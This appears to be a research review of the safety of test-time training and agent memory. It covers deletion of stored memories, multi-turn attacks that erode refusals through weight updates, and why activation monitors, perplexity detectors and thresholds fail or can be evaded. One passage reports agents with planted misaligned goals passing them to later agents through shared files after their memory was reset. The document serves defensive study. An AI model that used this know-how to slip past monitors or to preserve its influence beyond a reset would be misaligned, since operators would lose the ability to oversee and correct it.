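Stored memories add more copies of what a user wrote. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, had a language model write memories of long conversations that contained planted secrets, then used ordinary deletion to remove the messages containing them. An attacker with all the stored files and current encryption keys could recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Even when the researchers made the original messages unreadable, 67 secrets remained in the summaries and facts the model had written. When they also made unreadable every memory the model had written while a deleted message was in its context, the attacker recovered none.

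How much an attacker can recover depends on their access. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit done by querying the models rather than searching their files. When only the original text was deleted, the worst leakage on a measure of word-for-word extraction was 0.20 for a Gemma model and 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini.

Complete deletion can be expensive. If a memory draws on f messages and a user deletes each message with probability p, the chance that the memory survives is about

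(1 − p)^f

With p = 1%, a memory based on four messages has a 3.9% chance of being lost, and one based on 130 messages has a 73% chance. Ameur and colleagues measured similar losses of 3.8% for memories written from four messages at a time and 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions. The operator can have the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining text, which takes one model call for each affected session or group of messages.

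Text still has an advantage over weights because its pieces remain separate. An operator can delete one summary and keep the rest, whereas a weight holds the combined effect of every update. But the operator needs a record of which messages went into each summary, just as removing a weight update requires snapshots or a log. Without that record, cleaning a memory can be very difficult. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that poisoned entries can become indistinguishable from legitimate ones as an agent's behaviour adjusts to them. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) adds that cached answers and saved skills can stay in use after their source is gone.

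The defender's claim is therefore mostly right about what an operator can decide in advance. The operator can discard adapters, separate users and keep snapshots. Without these precautions, it may be unable to remove one person's influence from shared weights without discarding or repeating much other training.

Operators don't fully control text either. The survey of memory security describes agents that researchers had given misaligned goals through their system prompts. When the researchers turned off the agents' memory, some agents passed the goals on to later agents through shared files. So an agent that can write to files may preserve an influence after a reset without any change to its weights.

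### Actions that no reset undoes

Restoring the weights or deleting the text changes only what the model does next. It doesn't recover money that a customer service agent has refunded, or a file that an assistant has sent to an attacker because of a false memory. Ameur and colleagues note that no storage scheme can erase information that someone copied before the deletion request.

The longer an influence persists, the more chances it has to cause a harmful action. Suppose a planted memory or a poisoned adapter has a 5% chance of causing one in each task, independently of the others. Over 50 tasks, the chance of at least one harmful action is 92%. If the operator resets the system after the first task, the chance stays at 5%. But even episodic TTT can do lasting damage if a single action is serious enough.

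Resets can also make an incident harder to investigate. Once a service discards an adapter, the exact weights that produced a harmful action no longer exist. To reconstruct them, the operator would need the training text, the settings and the random choices. Keeping those records means retaining data the user may have expected to be deleted when the session ended.

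## Which safeguards work on prompts but not on weight changes?

A reset can't undo the effects of a harmful answer that someone has already acted on, so a service also has to catch such answers before it sends them. Developers designed most safeguards for models whose weights stay fixed. A filter that runs on a separate model should keep working under test-time training, because the training doesn't change the filter's weights. A safeguard that instructs the adapted model or reads its internal state may fail when that model changes.

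### Screening the input

Feng and colleagues screened each of the first eleven messages in their twelve-message attack with Qwen3Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and ended the session at the first unsafe label. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request, at message 6.56 on average. The filter would do the same for a frozen model, since the messages are identical and the filter doesn't depend on the chat model's weights.

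The screen was tested only on attacks, so nobody knows how many harmless conversations it would stop. The number could be large, because the screen has eleven chances to make a mistake in each conversation. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the screen would end about 10% of harmless conversations. If the chance were 5%, it would end about 43% of them.

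With TTT, the service could answer a flagged message as usual but leave it out of the training, so a false alarm would lose one update instead of a whole conversation. Feng and colleagues' tests with substitute training text suggest that leaving out flagged messages would remove much of the extra harm. But they replaced all eleven messages, whereas the screen would have let five or six through before its first flag, so this exact policy remains untested.

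Input screening should work less well on attacks that avoid explicit harmful requests until the end, such as the analogies and indirect questions in the same study. But weight updates gave these attacks no consistent advantage. The most damaging updates in these experiments came from text that a filter could recognise as harmful.

That may not hold when a reader can't see how the training data will affect the model. Fifty ordinary instructions contain nothing for a text filter to flag, even if training on them weakens the model's refusals. A customer could also hide harmful training data in a cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) proposes scoring the data with a monitor on the model's internal activations. The provider would reject data that scores above a threshold and review data that scores in a band below it.

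### Instructions and written reasoning

A model's weights determine how it responds to safety instructions in a prompt, so a gradient step can change how strongly it follows them without any change to their text. The final refusal that countered many-shot jailbreaking has the same weakness in principle, but no one appears to have tested it on an adapted model. Antonelli and colleagues kept each model's default system prompt during their attacks, but refusals still disappeared. A prompt written to resist the attack might do better.

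*Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a defence that should be less exposed to weight changes. A separate defender assesses each query, refuses the clearly dangerous ones itself, and passes the rest to the main model with safety text added. Only the effect of the added text depends on the main model's weights.

A service can also have a person or another model read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. With a prompt attack, that reasoning comes from weights the developer has had a chance to study. After an update, the changed weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and the update may also have changed how the two are related. The conversation experiments can't show whether this happens, because Feng and colleagues turned step-by-step reasoning off.

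### Monitors that read activations

There is much more evidence on activation monitors. The usual kind is a linear probe, which takes the model's activations h at the end of a prompt and computes

score = w · h + b

The developer learns w and b from labelled examples, and the monitor flags a prompt when its score reaches a threshold. These monitors take little compute and can flag a request before the model writes anything. But w is a direction in one model's activations, and a weight update can shift those activations.

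Suppose harmless prompts produce activations near (0, 0), harmful ones produce activations near (2, 0), and the monitor's probe has weight vector w = (1, 0). Harmful prompts then score about 2. If an update moves their activations to around (0, 2), they score about 0, like the harmless ones, and the monitor misses them. The two groups are still as far apart as before, so a new probe with w = (0, 1) would separate them.

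In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how often this kind of failure occurs by training probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applying the frozen probes to updated versions of the same models. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table gives the share of tests, across different monitors, layers and training samples, in which the AUC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70.

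| Update | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantisation changes weights throughout the model but did almost no harm, so changing the weights doesn't necessarily break a monitor. The harm seems to depend on whether the change moves the activations that the monitor uses.

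Some monitors degraded much more often than others. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of tests for private-information monitors, 35.9% for harmful-request monitors, and 7.9% for the monitor that distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

The updated model usually still contained the information the probes needed. In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found that retraining restored high accuracy even after they trained a model against its own probes. Recovery was less complete in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). Reinforcement learning on a coding task lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, and retraining the probe at each checkpoint raised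 the score only to 0.792.

Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 monitors that needed it, by the lenient criterion of recovering at least half the lost AUC. The harmful-request monitors recovered fully, with AUCs of 0.954–0.958 compared with 0.951 originally.

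These results come from ordinary fine-tuning with harmless aims. A few steps of TTT might move the activations less, but they might do more damage if an attacker chose the data. A provider would also have to refit the repair after every update.

### When the ranking survives but the alarm fails

An update can make a monitor's old threshold unreliable even if the monitor still ranks prompts correctly. Suppose three harmless prompts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, two harmful ones score 0.6 and 0.8, and the monitor flags any score of 0.5 or higher. If an update adds 0.3 to every score, the AUC stays at 1, but the monitor now flags two of the harmless prompts.

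Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in these failures, so a provider that checked only the AUC would have missed them all.

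None of Shire and Kim's 18 monitors had gone stale by Duan's criteria, which seems to conflict with Duan's 43% in the table above. The studies used different updates, and Duan tested every monitor at six layers, including ones a developer might not choose, while Shire and Kim tested each monitor at its selected layer. The 43% may therefore overstate how often a carefully chosen monitor goes stale.

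Resetting the monitor's threshold using stored harmless prompts returned the false alarm rate to its target in all nine tests of the first phase. But the reset is vulnerable to tampering with those prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of 1,000 stored prompts with selected harmful ones, the reset monitor flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A service that adapted to every query would also have to run its stored prompts through the new weights each time, which could take far more computation than answering the query.

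Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the monitor to miss one category of harm. The attack worked for one of the three categories they targeted, in three of five runs, without setting off checks on the AUC or the false-alarm rate. A check on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories caught it. This attacker controlled the new weights directly, so the result doesn't show that someone could do the same by uploading a few examples.

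A different kind of monitor may need fewer repairs. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of other prompts, called anchors:

angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

If an update rotates all the activations together, these angles don't change, and neither does the monitor's input. Real updates aren't pure rotations, but Bakker and Louizos found that their monitors held up better than standard ones after LoRA training on refusal data. The service still has to run the anchors, 300 or 600 in their main experiments, through each new version of the model.

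### Screening the output and keeping logs

An output filter can work on any text, whichever weights produced it. Feng and colleagues compared three guard models with human labels on 200 responses from sessions with frozen or updating weights. The best, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, matched the human labels on 89.5% of responses, missing one harmful response and wrongly flagging 20 harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 matched only 67% and missed 46 harmful responses.

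So a provider's choice of filter matters a great deal. It's less clear whether updates make outputs harder to judge, because the results don't separate the two kinds of session. Half the sample was also made up of responses that another judge had already labeled harmful, so error rates on normal traffic could be quite different. Broken outputs inflate measured attack rates, but they are less of a problem here because blocking them withholds nothing useful.

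Logs let an operator replay an attack later, though they don't stop it. Replay isn't exact even with fixed weights. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changes in batch size and numerical precision flipped fewer than one in a thousand monitor verdicts on prompts, but did change some generated tokens. Under TTT, similar rounding differences could enter the gradients and then the weights. Saving the adapter would avoid having to rebuild it. For an 8-billion-weight model at rank 16, the adapter would probably take up less than 100 megabytes, which is small for one session but a lot for millions.

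### A detector for harmful updates

A provider can also test the adapted weights directly before using them to generate an answer. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector based on perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The less probable a text is under the model, the higher its perplexity. An update that weakens refusals should make harmful answers more probable and so lower their perplexity.

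The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with a reference answer. For each question i, it computes how far the update lowered the perplexity of that answer:

Dᵢ = perplexity before − perplexity after

It then divides the mean of these 100 numbers by their standard deviation, and flags the update if the result, d, is above a threshold. For example, if perplexity falls by 6 on half the answers and by 2 on the other half, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2, so d is about 2. The threshold for Qwen3 8B was 0.77.

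The detector caught every attack in the test, in which four small models trained for five LoRA steps on harmful demonstrations. It raised false alarms on at most 2% of harmless instructions and maths problems, or no more than one per model, with about 50 held-out requests of each kind per model. The detector doesn't use the training data as input, so it might catch harmless-looking data that weakens refusals broadly, although nobody has tested this.

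Feng and colleagues ran the detector on 100 sessions of the conversation attack with Qwen3 8B. The attack had succeeded in 73 of them, but the detector flagged none of the 100. It still flagged none after they lowered the threshold to 0.736 by recalibrating it on their own data.

The arithmetic explains why a change specific to one request can escape. Suppose an update lowers the perplexity of one reference answer by x and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The mean is x/100 and the standard deviation is x/10, so d is 0.1 however large x is. If the update lowers k of the 100 answers by the same amount, then

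d ≈ √(k / (100 − k))

which passes 0.77 only when k reaches 38. The detector therefore responds to updates that weaken refusals across many topics, as training on compliant openings does. The conversation attack mainly affected the request that its own messages had led up to.

Giving the detector a better set of questions wouldn't necessarily help. The attacks and the detector used the same 100 JailbreakBench behaviours, so the set already included each session's target. The conversation updates also trained only on questions, which probably lowered the perplexity of the answers less than training on compliant openings would have.

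Feng and colleagues then tried scoring every update and taking the highest of the eleven scores. At the original threshold, this flagged 80% of attack sessions and 81% of harmless ones. After they recalibrated the threshold to allow up to 5% false alarms, the method caught only 6 of 50 new attacks.

A more promising check would use the user's actual request. Before answering, the service could compare how likely the original and adapted weights are to comply with it, and treat a large increase as suspicious even if nothing else had changed. This might have caught some of the successful sessions, but no one has tested it, and it would still miss compliance that comes from the conversation itself.

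Antonelli and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knew or guessed the private questions could train the model so that its perplexity on them doesn't change. They took their own questions from a public benchmark, so a real provider would need to write new ones.

### Limiting what an update can do

Under TTT, the provider can restrict the learning process itself, a safeguard with no equivalent for prompts. The easiest restriction is a cap on the number of gradient steps, but a cap that stops one attack may not stop another. Two LoRA steps on five demonstrations left most of Qwen3 32B's refusals intact. When Antonelli and colleagues instead trained the model on the opening of a compliant answer to each harmful request, two steps made it comply at least once with 80% of the requests.

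Reducing the weight given to each training text may not help either. The service that Feng and colleagues built multiplies a message's loss by

λ e^(s − τ)

where s is the model's average loss on the message. It skips messages with a loss below the threshold τ. Raising τ from 0 to 3 makes each multiplier about 20 times smaller, yet it changed attack success by at most 4 percentage points. The likely reason is that the optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a constant factor mostly cancels out. A provider would do better to cap the learning rate or the measured change in the weights.

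A low adapter rank offers little protection, because a rank-one change can already disable refusals. Projection is more targeted. If s is a vector of length 1 in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely, the provider can remove that part of the gradient step g before applying it:

g′ = g − (g · s)s

For instance, if s is (1, 0) and g is (3, 4), the projected step is (0, 4). To first order, this step does not change the harmful answer.

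Duan cites several recent methods that try to protect refusal directions, or particular layers and subspaces, during fine-tuning. Neither of the main TTT attack studies tested such a method. The conversation attack would be hard to defend against this way, because a direction the provider computed from other requests might not cover the one under attack. Directions also shift as the weights change. The earlier finding that training can get around frozen safety weights is another reason for caution.

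Safety examples mixed into the training data produce gradients that push the model towards refusing. The closest evidence comes from Khattar and colleagues, who found that models trained on their own majority answers to harmful requests usually became safer but worse at maths. Training on a small number of fixed refusals might harm maths performance less, but that would need testing against an attacker who can respond by supplying more data.

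Regularisation is a gentler option that penalises an update for moving the model too far from its original behaviour. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes an adaptive form for fine-tuning and investigates whether a probe can predict harmful behaviour from activations before the model writes anything. When test-time adaptation takes only a handful of steps per query, adaptive regularisation has less time to adjust than in ordinary fine-tuning.

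### Test-time adaptation used for safety

Adapting at test time can also make a model safer. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) take gradient steps on the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, leaving the text and the model's weights unchanged. Their method is therefore related to TTT but not an example of it.

The model first writes a response, and OpenAI's moderation service scores it from 0 to 1 on 13 kinds of harm. The method uses the highest score, Φ. If it is above 0.1, the system adds random noise to the prompt's vectors X in several different ways and scores the response to each version. It estimates the gradient as

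g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

where Uᵢ is the noise, μ is its scale, and N is the number of noisy versions. The system then moves X a fixed distance against g and tries again, up to ten times. The new vectors stay close enough to the old ones that each still corresponds to its original token.

Flagged responses to 2,000 disguised harmful prompts fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 165 to 0 for Qwen3 14B, and to 0 for two other models. They fell only from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B. The optimisation took 12 to 28 seconds per prompt on average.

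The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the same moderation service guides the method and scores its results. The system stops once the score is low, and a filter that withheld flagged responses would also reach zero. Unlike such a filter, the method could give the user a harmless answer instead of an error message. Saglam and Kalogerias checked that moderation scores stayed low on harmless prompts, but this doesn't measure whether the answers were still useful.

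Their method could in principle run on a model after TTT. But they say it amplifies a model's existing safety training and can't fully replace it, which is also how they explain the weaker results on Gemma. If TTT had already removed most refusals, small changes to the input might not produce a safe response.

### Tested and inferred results

The table compares how well each safeguard works against attacks through the prompt and through weight updates. "Tested" means that someone measured the safeguard in that situation or a close one, and "inferred" means that the entry is based on how the safeguard works.

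| Safeguard | Attack through the prompt | Attack through weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Tested: flagged all 100 conversations; false alarms unknown | Tested: same result, since the messages are the same. Inferred: misses harmless-looking data |
| Safety text in the prompt | Tested: one final refusal stopped most many-shot attacks | Inferred: less reliable, because the update can change the model's response to it |
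| Activation monitor | Tested: median AUC of 0.85 to 0.99 with the original weights | Tested on ordinary fine-tuning: often needs repair. Inferred for TTT |
| Reading the reasoning | Inferred: developers can check it on the weights in use | Inferred: less reliable, because the update can change the reasoning too |
| Output screening | Tested on mixed sessions: 67% to 89.5% agreement with people | Tested on the same mixed sessions |
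| Replay from logs | Tested: close, but some tokens differ | Inferred: also needs the adapter or a record of every update |
| Perplexity detector | Not applicable | Tested: caught all attacks using demonstrations and none of the conversation attacks |
| Cap on gradient steps | Not applicable | Tested: one or two steps are enough to break many models |
| Leaving flagged messages out of training | Not applicable | Inferred: should remove much of the extra harm from conversation attacks |
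| Gradient projection | Not applicable | Inferred: depends on knowing the harmful direction |
| Safety examples in the update | Not applicable | Tested in test-time reinforcement learning: usually safer, but less accurate. Inferred for other TTT |
| Adjusting the prompt's vectors | Tested: no flagged responses on four of five models | Inferred: weaker if the update has removed refusals |
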